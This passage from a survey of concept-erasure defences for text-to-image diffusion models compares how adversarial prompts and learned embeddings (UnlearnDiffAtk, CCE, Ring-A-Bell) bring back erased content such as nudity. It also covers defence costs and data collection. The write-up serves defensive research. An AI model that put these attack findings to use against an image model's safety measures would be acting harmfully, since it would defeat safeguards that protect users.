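The three attacks that produce ordinary text mostly fail. But the PEZ and PH2P results are weaker evidence than they look, because Zhang and colleagues give no figures for these attacks against the original model or plain ESD, so the attacks may do poorly against any model. PEZ also doesn't adapt to the defence, since it uses only CLIP and, as Kim and Qi note, needs no access to the diffusion model.

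UnlearnDiffAtk is the more serious test, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as unseen because its objective differs from that of the attack used in training. The training attack needs the original model as a guide, while UnlearnDiffAtk relies only on the defended model's ability to recognise the concept. But both attacks put learned tokens in front of a prompt, so UnlearnDiffAtk is only partly new.

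The P4D attack shares AdvUnlearn's training objective, so it can help show whether AdvUnlearn has overfitted to that objective. Against AdvUnlearn, P4D succeeded on 19.72% of 142 prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk on 21.13%, a difference of two prompts. Zhang and colleagues say they expected P4D to do worse because of the shared objective. But P4D also did worse than UnlearnDiffAtk against ESD and UCE, by about two and four percentage points respectively, and neither of those methods trains against attacks. The comparison therefore shows no sign that AdvUnlearn overfitted to its own attack objective.

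*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) later reports less favourable results for AdvUnlearn. It separates static attackers, who prepare their prompts without knowing the defended model, from adaptive ones, who have its weights. In its tests against AdvUnlearn, the static attack MMA-Diffusion had a higher ASR (27.3%) than the adaptive UnlearnDiffAtk (21.1%), while Ring-A-Bell, also static, reached 16.0%.

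That is hard to reconcile with the SafeText tests, in which AdvUnlearn removed almost all exposed body parts under MMA-Diffusion. SafeText counts body parts instead of images, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the same row of results, AdvUnlearn has an ASR of 26% on ordinary I2P prompts, worse than the undefended model's 17.9%. The 26% may be a misprint, so the whole row deserves some caution.

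### Learned embeddings

Learned embeddings are where AdvUnlearn gives way. For nudity, CCE succeeded nearly twice as often as UnlearnDiffAtk, and for Van Gogh's style 14 times as often. *SuMa* (2025), which proposes a defence of its own, also found AdvUnlearn and RACE vulnerable to CCE. Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026), in *BARRIER*, measured a wider gap still:

| Method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE |
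|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.73% | 90.27% | 90.52% | 94.73% |
| ESD | 3.15% | 43.15% | 35.79% | 86.31% |
| MACE | 6.31% | 41.93% | 5.26% | 66.31% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05% | 3.40% | 0.00% | 66.31% |
| STEREO | 1.05% | 4.21% | 2.10% | 4.21% |
| BARRIER | 3.15% | 37.89% | 16.84% | 13.68% |

AdvUnlearn's ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk is 3.40% in *BARRIER* and 21.13% in its own paper. The two teams seem to have used different prompts, since Zhang and colleagues' percentages for nudity are multiples of 1/142, while most of those in *BARRIER* are multiples of 1/95. Miksa and colleagues say they followed the test setup of STEREO's developers. UnlearnDiffAtk also succeeded less often in their test against every model that appears in both papers. Its success rate was 90.27% instead of 100% against the undefended model, and 43.15% instead of 73.24% against ESD.

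The embedding test showed the opposite pattern, with 66.31% for AdvUnlearn compared with 39.44% in its own paper. CCE's strength depends on the example pictures and the length of the search, so differences in either could explain the gap. Figures from the two papers are not directly comparable, but both papers show AdvUnlearn to be much weaker against learned embeddings than against text.

*SuMa* attributes this to the size of the search space. A prompt attack has to build its input from the model's vocabulary. During the search, each position in the prompt holds non-negative weights over the known words, which must add up to 1. A learned embedding, by contrast, can be any list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation and add that the technique behind CCE can teach a model objects it has never encountered. If so, some of CCE's successes may come from teaching the concept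 again instead of finding what remains of it.

The size of the search can't be the whole explanation, because AdvUnlearn and RACE both train against learned embeddings at every step and still fail against them. AdvUnlearn does much better against real words, which its training attacker never uses. CCE searches differently from that attacker, which runs a short search and always keeps the word "nudity" beside its prefix. CCE uses several pictures of the concept to look for one embedding that works in many prompts.

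### A better attacker in the training loop

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, also blame the search. A denoiser's error depends on the denoising step and the random noise, so the true strength of an attack is an average over all steps and all noise. Calculating that average each time the attacker adjusts the embedding would take far too much computation. According to Yin and colleagues, AdvUnlearn instead uses one random sample of step and noise for each adjustment, and RACE uses one for the entire search.

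Suppose embedding A gives an error of 0.1 at one denoising step and 0.9 at another, while embedding B gives 0.3 at both. B is the stronger attack because its average error is lower, 0.3 compared with 0.5 for A. An attacker who measures only the first of these steps will choose A, and the defender will then train against the weaker attack.

To test the idea, Yin and colleagues took three models from which ESD had only partly erased a concept and ran ten-step searches with different numbers of samples. They generated 100 images from each set of results and measured how well the images matched the concept with the CLIP score. A higher score means a better attack.

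| Samples per search | Van Gogh | Nudity | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.27 | 26.16 | 25.23 |
| 10 (AdvUnlearn's approach) | 27.24 | 23.35 | 24.32 |
| 1 (RACE's approach) | 24.77 | 22.64 | 23.95 |
| 1, with Yin and colleagues' correction | 26.69 | 23.42 | 24.08 |

The diagnosis fits RACE well and AdvUnlearn only partly. For Van Gogh's style, ten samples did as well as 100, yet CCE still brought the style back in 28% of attempts on AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn takes 30 samples per search instead of ten and starts a new search 1,000 times during training, so its attacks should cover a wider range than one short search would.

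The correction in the last row is the core of their method, S-GRACE. It adds a second term to the attacker's loss:

ℓ_attack = ‖ε − ε_new(zₜ, c′, t)‖² + λ · [1 − cos(T(c), T(c′))]

Here ε is the added noise, c is the target concept, c′ is the attack and T is the original text encoder. The new term keeps the attack close in meaning to the target, so a single unlucky sample can't move it far from that meaning.

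The defender then trains the text encoder, written T_new, on each attack that the search finds:

[1 + cos(T(c), T_new(c′))] + 1.2 · [1 − cos(T(c′), T_new(c′))]

The first bracket pushes the attack's embedding away from the target. The second keeps it near its old position, so that it moves to something similar instead of nonsense. Suppose an attack starts with a similarity of 0.8 to the target. Its similarity to its old position is 1, so the loss is 1.8. If training turns the embedding until it is perpendicular to the target, with a similarity of 0.6 to its old position, the loss falls to 1 + 1.2 × 0.4 = 1.48. A third term preserves the embeddings of 16 harmless keywords, suggested by the language model GPT-4, that often appear alongside the target.

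S-GRACE needs only 32 attack embeddings, which makes it much quicker to train than AdvUnlearn. For nudity, Yin and colleagues report these success rates:

| Method | No attack | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 5.00% | 49.00% | 19.72% | 47.00% | 71.13% |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.75% | 19.72% | 16.90% | 21.13% | 57.75% |
| STEREO | 3.52% | 29.58% | 7.75% | 30.99% | 5.63% |
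| S-GRACE | 2.11% | 14.79% | 5.63% | 12.68% | 59.86% |

They measured some of these figures themselves and copied others, including AdvUnlearn's results for P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, from earlier papers.

Much of S-GRACE's robustness depends on the extra term in the attacker's loss. Without it (λ = 0), UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 73.94% of the time, about as often as against plain ESD. The rate was 12.68% at λ = 0.1 but rose to 37.32% at λ = 0.5, so a developer would have to tune λ for each concept. The choice of language model also affects the rate, which was 23.94% with keywords from Llama-3, a smaller model.

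S-GRACE did best on narrow concepts. Averaged over ordinary prompts and the three prompt attacks, the success rates against it were 2% for churches, 1% for parachutes and 0% for garbage trucks, compared with 5%, 12.5% and 4% for AdvUnlearn. It did worse on broad concepts, averaging 22.52% for violence, far better than RACE's 58.30%, and 50.68% for illegal activity. When Yin and colleagues generated pictures from the attack embeddings for these two concepts, the pictures drifted away from the target in every round of training, and adversarial training can only erase content that its attacks find.

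S-GRACE roughly halved AdvUnlearn's average rate on ordinary prompts and prompt attacks, from 16.38% to 8.80%, but made no progress against CCE's learned embeddings, where its rate was 59.86% and AdvUnlearn's was 57.75% (last column of the table). Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that CCE captures the concept better because it uses far more samples than their single-sample search. If they are right, their correction makes that search more accurate but not as thorough as CCE.

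### Does STEREO generalise?

STEREO holds against learned embeddings in both comparisons. Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), who developed it in *STEREO*, use adversarial training only to find weaknesses. Their method has two stages:

1. The software erases the concept, searches for an embedding that brings it back, erases that too, and repeats the cycle. It keeps the embeddings it finds.
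2. It returns to the original model and erases the concept from it in a single round of fine-tuning, using the collected embeddings.

Starting again from the original model matters because repeated erasure tends to degrade a model's other abilities. Even so, *SuMa* found that STEREO's resistance to CCE came with lower image quality.

According to Yin and colleagues, the embeddings in STEREO's first stage come from CCE itself, so an ASR of 4% or 6% under CCE doesn't show that STEREO generalises to attacks it wasn't trained against. Other attacks are a fairer test, but the papers disagree on the results. In *BARRIER*, 4.21% of UnlearnDiffAtk's attempts succeeded against STEREO, while Yin and colleagues measured 30.99%. Xiang and colleagues, the developers of VisualErase, found 25.4% when they counted with NudeNet.

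In Yin and colleagues' results, AdvUnlearn beats STEREO against UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, but STEREO does better by a factor of ten against CCE. Each defence does best against the kind of search it trained on, as overfitting would predict. The overfitting is only partial, since STEREO still cuts UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate by more than two thirds from 100% on the undefended model.

These figures also suggest that learned embeddings are not simply a harder version of prompt attacks. If they were, a defence that stopped them should stop prompt attacks more easily, but STEREO does not do so here. A likely reason is that CCE looks for one embedding that works across many prompts, while UnlearnDiffAtk tailors its tokens to each prompt. A model can resist the shared embedding and still be vulnerable to tokens tailored to a particular prompt.

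STEREO does worse on inputs further from its training. In the earlier recovery tests, it was more vulnerable when completing a partly finished image or when the attack used inversion without text.

### Robustness without any attacks in training

BARRIER resists learned embeddings better than AdvUnlearn, although its training includes no attacks. Its erasure step resembles SalUn's, in that the model learns to treat "a photo of a nude person" like "a photo of a person wearing clothes", using 800 pictures of each that the original model generated. BARRIER differs from SalUn in how it protects everything else.

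The software records the activations (internal values) that the unsafe pictures produce in chosen layers and finds the few directions in which these vary most. Along each direction, the layer may change freely between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Training protects a margin on both sides of this range by penalising the largest possible change in the layer's output anywhere in the margin.

For example, suppose that along one direction the unsafe pictures mostly produce values between −1 and 1, and the upper margin runs from 1 to 3. If training changes the layer's weight for that direction by 0.2, the output changes by 0.2 to 0.6 across the margin, and the penalty is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. In the free region, between −1 and 1, the output changes by at most 0.2. The penalty therefore also limits erasure, because a linear layer can't change its output much in the free region without also changing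 it in the margin. Miksa and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

BARRIER let through 13.68% of CCE attacks, compared with 66.31% for AdvUnlearn, but 37.89% of UnlearnDiffAtk attacks, compared with 3.40% for AdvUnlearn. Miksa and colleagues write that AdvUnlearn and STEREO have lower attack success rates because their developers optimised them against these attacks. Their own results contradict this for AdvUnlearn under CCE, where its rate is higher than BARRIER's. A defence can evidently resist learned embeddings without being trained against attacks, but that resistance doesn't extend to adversarial prompts.

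Mansi and colleagues report even lower success rates for prompt attacks on their own method, TRuST, which also involves no attacks in training. P4D succeeded 0.27% of the time and UnlearnDiffAtk 1.18%. At each step, TRuST finds the cross-attention weights that most affect how well the picture matches the unwanted concept and weakens them. The attacks in that comparison work only through prompts, so these figures are not evidence that TRuST protects equally well against learned embeddings.

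### New models and inputs that aren't text

An attack can also be new to a defence because the surrounding model has changed. AdvUnlearn's text encoder kept some of its protection when Zhang and colleagues moved it to other models, and Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with S-GRACE's encoder. S-GRACE had a lower attack success rate than AdvUnlearn on DreamShaper (43.97% against 61.27%) and Protogen (23.24% against 42.96%), but a higher one on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (22.70% against 16.20%).

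This is evidence against overfitting. UnlearnDiffAtk attacks the whole model, so it could exploit denoisers that were not used to train the defence, and the encoder still blocked many of its attacks. The unevenness is plausible because further training can change how a denoiser responds to an embedding, so an embedding that is harmless in one model may be harmful in another. A developer who adds a ready-made encoder to a heavily modified model would need to test the combination.

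In M-ErasureBench, inverted latents, which bypass the prompt, could bring back erased objects almost every time against Receler, despite its adversarial training. Defences that change only the text encoder are probably no less vulnerable, because the encoder never processes the starting latent.

The criticism that adversarial training overfits is therefore partly right. Adversarial training protects well against new wordings and against new objectives for the same kind of search. It gives some protection when the denoiser changes, and less for concepts as broad as violence or illegal activity. It doesn't reliably protect against a more thorough search for embeddings or against inputs other than text. STEREO shows that developers can fix one of these weaknesses by including the missing attack in training, provided they already know about it.

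## How do the defences compare in safety, image quality and computing cost?

Developers usually choose the prompts, detector and rival methods used to test their own defence. This is one reason AdvUnlearn's attack success rate (ASR) under the same attack can be 3% in one paper and 21% in another. Chen and colleagues, at East China Normal University and Alibaba, tested 13 defences with the same procedure on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the settings from the original papers.

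### One test for 13 defences

The benchmark has four sets of unsafe prompts. I2P has 4,703 prompts, with one image per prompt. The 4chan set has 500 prompts and the Lexica set has 404, with three images per prompt. The last set has 30 prompts, made by inserting explicit phrases into a fixed template, with 20 images per prompt. I2P accounts for 59% of the 8,015 images. Annotators judged 42% of the undefended model's images unsafe, and the share ranged from 23% for the 4chan prompts to 76% for the template prompts.

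Every defence had to remove the same 14 terms, of which four relate to nudity (such as "seductive"), five to violence (such as "corpse" and "weapons") and five to horror (such as "distorted face"). Chen and colleagues generated 600 images from these terms for the four methods that also train on images.

The software asks a model that answers questions about pictures whether an image shows each of 14 listed terms, and flags the image if the probability of "yes" is above 0.5. An image with at least one flag for nudity, violence or horror counts as unsafe. The erasure uses the same 14 terms, so the scores don't measure harms missing from the list.

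To test the defences under attack, Chen and colleagues used Ring-A-Bell to produce 501 adversarial prompts (150 for nudity, 248 for violence and 103 for horror) and generated ten images from each prompt. The table gives the erasure proportion (EP), where higher is better, and the time needed to remove one concept on one GPU.

| Method | EP, ordinary prompts | EP, adversarial prompts | Training time |
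|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 91.81% | 96.09% | None |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 80.22% | 73.59% | None |
| Negative prompt | 71.65% | 34.25% | None |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.58% | 93.96% | 604 min 36 s |
| SalUn | 64.00% | 55.89% | 8 min 10 s |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 58.43% | 32.01% | None |
| Self-Discovery | 55.50% | 10.79% | 6 min 22 s |
| MACE | 33.51% | 84.99% | 1 min 3 s |
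| Concept ablation | 28.99% | 22.23% | 2 min 3 s |
| UCE | 26.09% | 45.57% | 2 min 11 s |
| ESD-x | 7.88% | 14.57% | 7 min 22 s |
| SPM | 5.54% | 5.79% | 153 min 19 s |
| ESD-u | 5.44% | 24.35% | 6 min 37 s |

AdvUnlearn is the best of the nine methods that change the model. But on ordinary prompts it did no better than a negative prompt, a standard feature of image software that steers the image away from a list of words and needs no training. AdvUnlearn's ten hours of adversarial training gave it an advantage only on adversarial prompts.

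### Why ESD scored so low

ESD's developers reported an 83% fall in nudity, but in this comparison the method removed about 5% of unsafe images. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to settings that suit one concept and don't carry over to others, and their tests of separate models for each theme support this. On I2P, ESD-u had an EP of 72% when the only target was the word "nudity", 64% with the four nudity terms, 18% with the five violence terms and 2% with the five horror terms.

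Violence and horror therefore explain much of the low score, but not all of it. Weighting the three theme scores by how often each theme appeared in the undefended model's I2P images gives an average of roughly 26%. The single model trained on all 14 terms scored only 6.4% on I2P, so combining the terms in one list probably lowered ESD-u's score by about another 20 points.

The benchmark therefore measures how well each method works against a broad list of harms with its published settings, which matters to a developer who wants a ready-made defence. It doesn't show how well ESD could do with stronger guidance or longer training. Like ESD, AdvUnlearn was tuned one concept at a time, but it did far better on the long list.

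### Ordinary and adversarial prompts on the same model

In the first table, several methods seem to do better under attack than without one, partly because of the test design. The scores for ordinary prompts come from models trained on all 14 terms, while the scores for adversarial prompts come from models trained on one theme at a time. MACE's scores of 34% on ordinary prompts and 85% on adversarial prompts therefore come from different models.

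The nudity results allow a fairer comparison, because the same nudity-only model was tested on both kinds of prompt. The FID and CLIP scores in this table use 10,000 COCO captions.

| Method | EP, I2P prompts | EP, adversarial prompts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 96.96% | 93.85% | 23.35 | 25.24 |
| Negative prompt | 83.06% | 6.02% | 20.40 | 25.86 |
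| SalUn | 80.93% | 73.72% | 18.14 | 25.54 |
| AdvUnlearn | 72.11% | 92.05% | 20.73 | 24.13 |
| MACE | 65.11% | 91.91% | 21.20 | 23.89 |
| UCE | 64.60% | 49.45% | 18.85 | 26.03 |
| ESD-u | 64.00% | 44.33% | 15.30 | 25.34 |
| Concept ablation | 46.75% | 4.01% | 18.93 | 26.05 |

Most defences were less effective under attack, and the negative prompt and concept ablation almost stopped working. But AdvUnlearn and MACE did better against adversarial prompts than against ordinary ones, probably because Ring-A-Bell writes the concept strongly into the prompt, which makes it easier for these defences to detect, while many I2P prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it. More than a quarter of the nudity from ordinary prompts still got past AdvUnlearn, and ordinary users are the most likely to come across it by accident.

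After about a minute of training, MACE came within a fraction of a point of AdvUnlearn on adversarial nudity prompts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to MACE acting on the image regions that show the concept, so it depends less on the prompt's wording. This advantage is smaller for abstract themes. For horror, MACE's EP under attack was 59.52%, against 83.57% for AdvUnlearn and 90.48% for the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion.

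These adversarial prompts were all ready-made, so an EP above 90% is weaker evidence of robustness than a low ASR under an adaptive attack such as UnlearnDiffAtk.

### What happens to ordinary pictures

In the nudity comparison, the models that lost the least image quality mostly have weak protection against attack. ESD-u has the best FID. Concept ablation and UCE have the highest CLIP scores, but adversarial prompts defeat them at least half the time. AdvUnlearn and MACE have the lowest CLIP scores, so their images follow the prompt less closely. The maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion is an exception, with the best EP on both kinds of prompt and a better CLIP score than AdvUnlearn, but it has the worst FID in the table.

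The damage to image quality is greater when the target is broader. When AdvUnlearn removed violence or horror instead of nudity, its CLIP score fell to 20.62 and 20.77, the lowest of all the methods on those themes. ESD-u scored 24.59 and 24.95. AdvUnlearn also had the lowest score on both themes on ImageReward, which predicts how people would rate an image for a given prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also found that AdvUnlearn loses less quality on narrower targets. It lowered the CLIP score from 0.311 to 0.305 for churches and 0.308 for Van Gogh's style, much smaller drops than for nudity. Its FID was also better than ESD's (18.06 against 20.95 for churches and 16.96 against 18.71 for Van Gogh), so a developer can remove a single object or style more robustly with very little loss of quality.

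Training on a long list of terms hurts some methods much more than others. MACE's FID rose from 21.20 when trained on nudity alone to 51.24 when trained on all 14 terms, and its CLIP score fell from 23.89 to 16.39. Both 14-term scores were the worst in the benchmark, and the model still let through two thirds of the unsafe images. ESD-u had the best FID with all 14 terms, 17.77, but this means little because the model had removed almost nothing.

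SalUn's ranking can depend heavily on its settings. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, its ASR for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk was 11.27%, better than AdvUnlearn's 21.13%, but its FID was a poor 33.62. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, SalUn had a better FID than AdvUnlearn but weaker protection against attack. The two teams used different attacks and very probably different training images, so their results don't establish which method is better.

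### Removing too much

FID and CLIP scores on everyday captions can miss damage close to the target. A defence against nudity might stop the model from drawing bare feet, for example. To detect this, Chen and colleagues propose the genital ratio difference (GRD):

GRD = EP for breasts, genitals and buttocks − EP for other body parts

The other parts include feet, armpits and bellies. NudeNet counts all the exposed parts. If a defence removes 80% of exposed genitals, breasts and buttocks and 70% of the other exposed parts, its GRD is 10 points. A negative GRD means the defence removed a larger share of the harmless parts than of the parts it targeted.

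| Method | GRD |
|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 12.03% |
| ESD-x | 10.33% |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.10% |
| Concept ablation | 8.14% |
| MACE | 3.46% |
| UCE | 3.41% |
| ESD-u | −0.30% |
| SalUn | −6.38% |

SalUn did worst of the 13. Chen and colleagues say this is because it learns what nudity is from unsafe pictures, and so associates the whole human body with nudity. That can't be the full explanation, because MACE also trains on unsafe pictures and has a positive score. SalUn also ties nudity to a set of safe pictures, and if these show fully clothed people, the model would learn to cover bellies and feet too.

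GRD should be read alongside EP. A defence that removes nearly all exposed skin cannot show a large difference, which is probably why the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion scores only 3.81%. At the other extreme, SPM scores 6.19% although it removed only about 8% of the nudity on I2P. AdvUnlearn's 10.10% is more impressive than either because it comes with a high EP.

### What adversarial training costs

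Zhang and colleagues report 78.57 seconds for each of AdvUnlearn's 1,000 training iterations on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU:

1,000 × 78.57 s = 78,570 s ≈ 21.8 hours

In their faster version, the attacker takes a single step instead of 30. It starts from a random prefix δ₀ and computes the gradient of the attack loss once, then moves every number in the prefix by the same amount α:

δ = δ₀ − α · sign(gradient of ℓ_attack at δ₀)

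The sign function keeps only whether each gradient is positive or negative. If α is 0.01 and two numbers in the prefix have gradients of 0.3 and −0.002, the first falls by 0.01 and the second rises by 0.01. This step is a good guess only when the loss changes steadily in one direction rather than curving, because the attacker doesn't check the result.

Training the fast version takes 12.13 seconds per iteration, or about 3.4 hours in total. However, the attack success rate (ASR) rises from 21.13% to 28.87%, which means 11 more successful prompts out of 142.

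The fast version uses one thirtieth as many attack steps but is only 6.5 times as fast. If every attack step takes the same time, each takes about 2.3 seconds, and the other work in each iteration, such as the update itself and the harmless prompts, takes about 9.8 seconds. Even if the attack took no time, training would still take about 2.7 hours, so reducing it further would require speeding up the rest of the loop.

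Timings vary widely between teams. Chen and colleagues measured about ten hours for AdvUnlearn on an A100 and under seven minutes for ESD, a 91-fold difference. Yin and colleagues, using a slower GPU, measured 19.5 hours for AdvUnlearn, 81% of it spent on the attack search, and 40 minutes for ESD, a 29-fold difference. Both differences are large enough to matter to a university laboratory or a small company, but ten or twenty hours on one GPU is a trivial expense for a company that trains its own image models.

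### Faster ways to get robustness

Yin and colleagues timed eight methods for the same task. The table gives their figures for nudity, with the ASR averaged over ordinary prompts and three prompt attacks (P4D, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk). The undefended model had an average ASR of 98.06%, an FID of 14.05 and a CLIP score of 31.34.

| Method | Time | Average ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
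| RECE | About 3 seconds | 39.79% | 14.45 | 30.95 |
| S-GRACE | 4 minutes | 8.80% | 15.01 | 29.44 |
| ESD | 40 minutes | 48.77% | 14.36 | 30.12 |
| STEREO | 40 minutes | 17.96% | 15.70 | 30.23 |
| CPE | 54 minutes | 17.78% | 13.89 | 31.19 |
| RACE | 72 minutes | 30.18% | 16.05 | 29.42 |
| Receler | 90 minutes | 25.33% | 14.10 | 31.02 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1,170 minutes | 16.38% | 15.04 | 29.30 |

RECE is fast because, like UCE, it calculates its new weights directly. It beat ESD on average, but it was still weak against UnlearnDiffAtk, which succeeded 65.49% of the time, compared with 80% against ESD and 21.13% against AdvUnlearn. Closed-form edits like these are therefore a useful first layer of defence that takes little computing, but a poor choice for anyone who expects determined attackers.

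S-GRACE took a tenth as long as ESD and STEREO, and about 1/290 as long as AdvUnlearn. It is faster because it uses only 32 attack embeddings, against the 800 that Yin and colleagues count for AdvUnlearn, and because its erasure step compares text embeddings directly, without computing gradients through the much larger denoiser. The average above leaves out learned-embedding attacks, which STEREO mostly stops and S-GRACE doesn't.

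CPE, which like Receler adds small modules to the denoiser, has the best FID and CLIP score of the eight defences and roughly matches AdvUnlearn's average ASR with under an hour of training. Its ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk was 30.28%, worse than AdvUnlearn's, so its good average depends heavily on its 0% ASR against Ring-A-Bell. The table shows that adversarial training need not take as long as it does in AdvUnlearn.

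Steering methods shift the extra computation from training to image generation. Safe Latent Diffusion makes a third noise prediction at each step, which increases the denoiser's work by about half. If this took one extra second per image, the added time would reach the ten hours that Chen and colleagues measured for AdvUnlearn after about 36,000 images, which a popular website might generate in minutes. For a hobbyist who makes a few hundred pictures, steering takes much less computing time.

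### Removing many concepts at once

Developers usually want to remove more than one concept. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested several methods of removing ten dog breeds from one model, then used a classifier to check whether the model could still draw the other breeds. The original model scored 100%.

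| Method | Erased breeds still recognised | Other breeds still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0.40% | 1.52% |
| UCE | 3.60% | 10.24% |
| RECE | 2.00% | 19.52% |
| ESD-u | 19.20% | 27.19% |
| SPM | 43.20% | 58.05% |
| Shi and colleagues' method | 26.80% | 91.90% |

The fastest edits removed the ten breeds almost perfectly, but they also removed most other dogs. This is compatible with UCE's earlier result, in which a model lost little quality after 100 artists were erased, because dog breeds resemble each other much more closely than COCO's everyday scenes resemble paintings. The test also favours Shi and colleagues' method, which they designed to protect closely related concepts. Even so, that method left more than a quarter of the erased breeds recognisable, which would be a serious failure rate if the ten concepts were harmful.

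They report that their method took 530 seconds on an A100 and SPM took 6,951 seconds, including preparation and image generation. Their method runs the U-Net twice at each step of image generation, so like other steering methods it adds computing time to every image.

### The three cases side by side

The benchmark includes plain unlearning and adversarial training but not the middle case, training on a fixed list of prompts. The closest substitutes are SafeText and DES, but their results were reported by their own developers under different test conditions. The entries for the middle case therefore show the size of the effect but can't be used to rank the defences.

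| Case | Ordinary prompts | Under attack | Image quality | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain unlearning | EP from 5% (ESD-u) to 64% (SalUn) | EP from 6% (SPM) to 85% (MACE) on ready-made prompts. ASR of 73% for ESD under UnlearnDiffAtk | Little damage for one narrow concept, but severe for MACE with 14 terms | 1 to 8 minutes for most methods, 2.5 hours for SPM |
| Training on a fixed list of prompts | DES cut the share of I2P images flagged by Q16 from 30% to 2% | ASR below 1% for DES on ready-made prompts and 18% under UnlearnDiffAtk | For DES, a slightly better FID than the original model and a CLIP score about 1 point lower | No timing beside the other methods. Probably far shorter than AdvUnlearn's, because there is no attack search |
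| Unlearning with attacks generated during training | EP of 71% for AdvUnlearn | EP of 94% for AdvUnlearn on ready-made prompts. ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk of 21% for AdvUnlearn and 13% for S-GRACE | Little damage for objects and styles, but the lowest CLIP scores in the benchmark for violence and horror | 10 to 22 hours for AdvUnlearn, about 3.4 hours with one-step attacks, 4 minutes for S-GRACE |

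## Why is it costly to collect representative unsafe images and prompts?

Training times don't include the work of gathering data. Someone has to find or generate harmful examples and check that each one is harmful, all without breaking the law. The amount of work depends on the defence.

### What each defence needs

| Defence | Harmful material | Harmless material |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | The concept's name | None |
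| UCE | The concept's name | A replacement, and usually a list of concepts to preserve |
| AdvUnlearn | The concept's name | 243 prompts about everyday objects |
| Concept ablation | The concept's name | About 1,000 generated images of the anchor concept |
| MACE | The concept's name and eight generated images of it | A generic replacement word |
| DUO | 64 to 256 generated images | A safe version of each image |
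| SalUn | Images that show the concept | Images that don't |
| SafeText | 30,000 unsafe prompts | 30,000 safe prompts |

A collection is representative if it covers roughly the range of harmful content that users will encounter. If every violent training picture shows a gunfight, the model may learn to avoid guns and still draw stabbings. A defence that needs only a word to specify the harm has a similar problem, because that word has to cover everything the developer wants to remove.

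Chen and colleagues had difficulty choosing the 14 terms for their benchmark of 13 defences. They listed 53 candidate words from earlier papers and company content policies, had the language model GPT-4o write prompts with them, and examined the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated. Some words were harmful in text but didn't produce harmful images. A prompt about discrimination might produce a picture of a person with no sign of discrimination, and "suicide" alone tended to produce sad pictures. "Blood" could belong to violence or to horror, depending on the scene.

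They then used a negative prompt to steer the model away from one word at a time, and counted how many unsafe images disappeared for related words. "Nudity" covered its theme well, removing all the unsafe images for "seductive", 80% for "sex" and 60% for "genitalia". "Violence" removed 74% for "fight" but only 39% for "blood", and "horror" removed only 5% for "human flesh". These percentages seem to come from 20 images or fewer per word, so small differences mean little, but the gap between nudity and horror is large. A developer can therefore rely on a single word much more safely for nudity than for horror.

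### Labelling 8,015 pictures

To find out what the undefended model produces, Chen and colleagues had three experts label each of the benchmark's 8,015 generated images for nudity, violence and horror, and took the majority view. The experts judged 42.30% of the images unsafe: 21.51% showed horror, 16.04% nudity and 10.97% violence. (Some images showed more than one.)

These rates determine the cost of a larger collection. A developer who wants 1,000 violent images at a rate of 10.97% needs

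1,000 / 0.1097 ≈ 9,100 generated images

and three judgements on each come to about 27,000. A GPU can generate the pictures in a few hours. If each judgement takes ten seconds, the labelling takes about 76 hours of human work, and that covers only one theme.

Better prompts would reduce the work, but the prompts that produce the most violence are also the least varied:

| Prompt set | Violent images | Images needed for 1,000 violent ones |
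|---|---|---|
| Template (30 phrases in one fixed sentence) | 33.17% | 3,015 |
| I2P (4,703 prompts from users) | 10.14% | 9,862 |
| Lexica (404 prompts from users) | 10.07% | 9,930 |
| 4chan (500 message-board posts) | 5.40% | 18,519 |

The template set would cut the labelling by two thirds, but a developer would end up with 1,000 variations on 30 phrases.

Developers also cannot save work by choosing prompts that sound harmful. They have to generate each image and look at it, because toxic wording is a poor predictor of whether the image is unsafe. In the benchmark, prompts with low or moderate toxicity scores produced safe and unsafe images in almost equal numbers. Only about 1% of the Lexica prompts were highly toxic, yet 54% of their images were unsafe.

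Software can do some of the screening. The question-answering model that the benchmark uses as its detector detected 95% of the images that the experts had marked as horror, while CLIP detected 48% and a classifier called MHSC detected 16%. A developer who prescreens images with a weak detector saves labour but ends up with images of the harms that software easily recognises.

Labelling may also harm the people who do it. If the same three experts labelled the whole benchmark, each looked at about 3,400 unsafe pictures. Content moderators do similar work, and some have sued Facebook over its effect on their mental health. It isn't clear how far their experience applies to researchers who label a few thousand generated images, but the risk is a good reason to prefer methods that expose fewer people to harmful pictures.

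### How many images does unlearning need?

People sometimes object that unlearning needs large collections of harmful images. Chen and colleagues tested this by training four methods on 20, 200 and 1,000 images for each theme. One of them, Self-Discovery, uses safe images to learn a direction inside the model that leads away from the unwanted concept. The table shows the results for nudity, with the erasure proportion (EP) measured on I2P prompts.

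| Method | EP, 20 images | EP, 200 images | EP, 1,000 images | FID, 20 images | FID, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | 47.57% | 46.75% | 47.67% | 18.89 | 18.92 |
| MACE | 64.60% | 65.11% | 64.91% | 21.56 | 21.67 |
| Self-Discovery | 18.36% | 72.92% | 83.77% | 18.57 | 31.62 |
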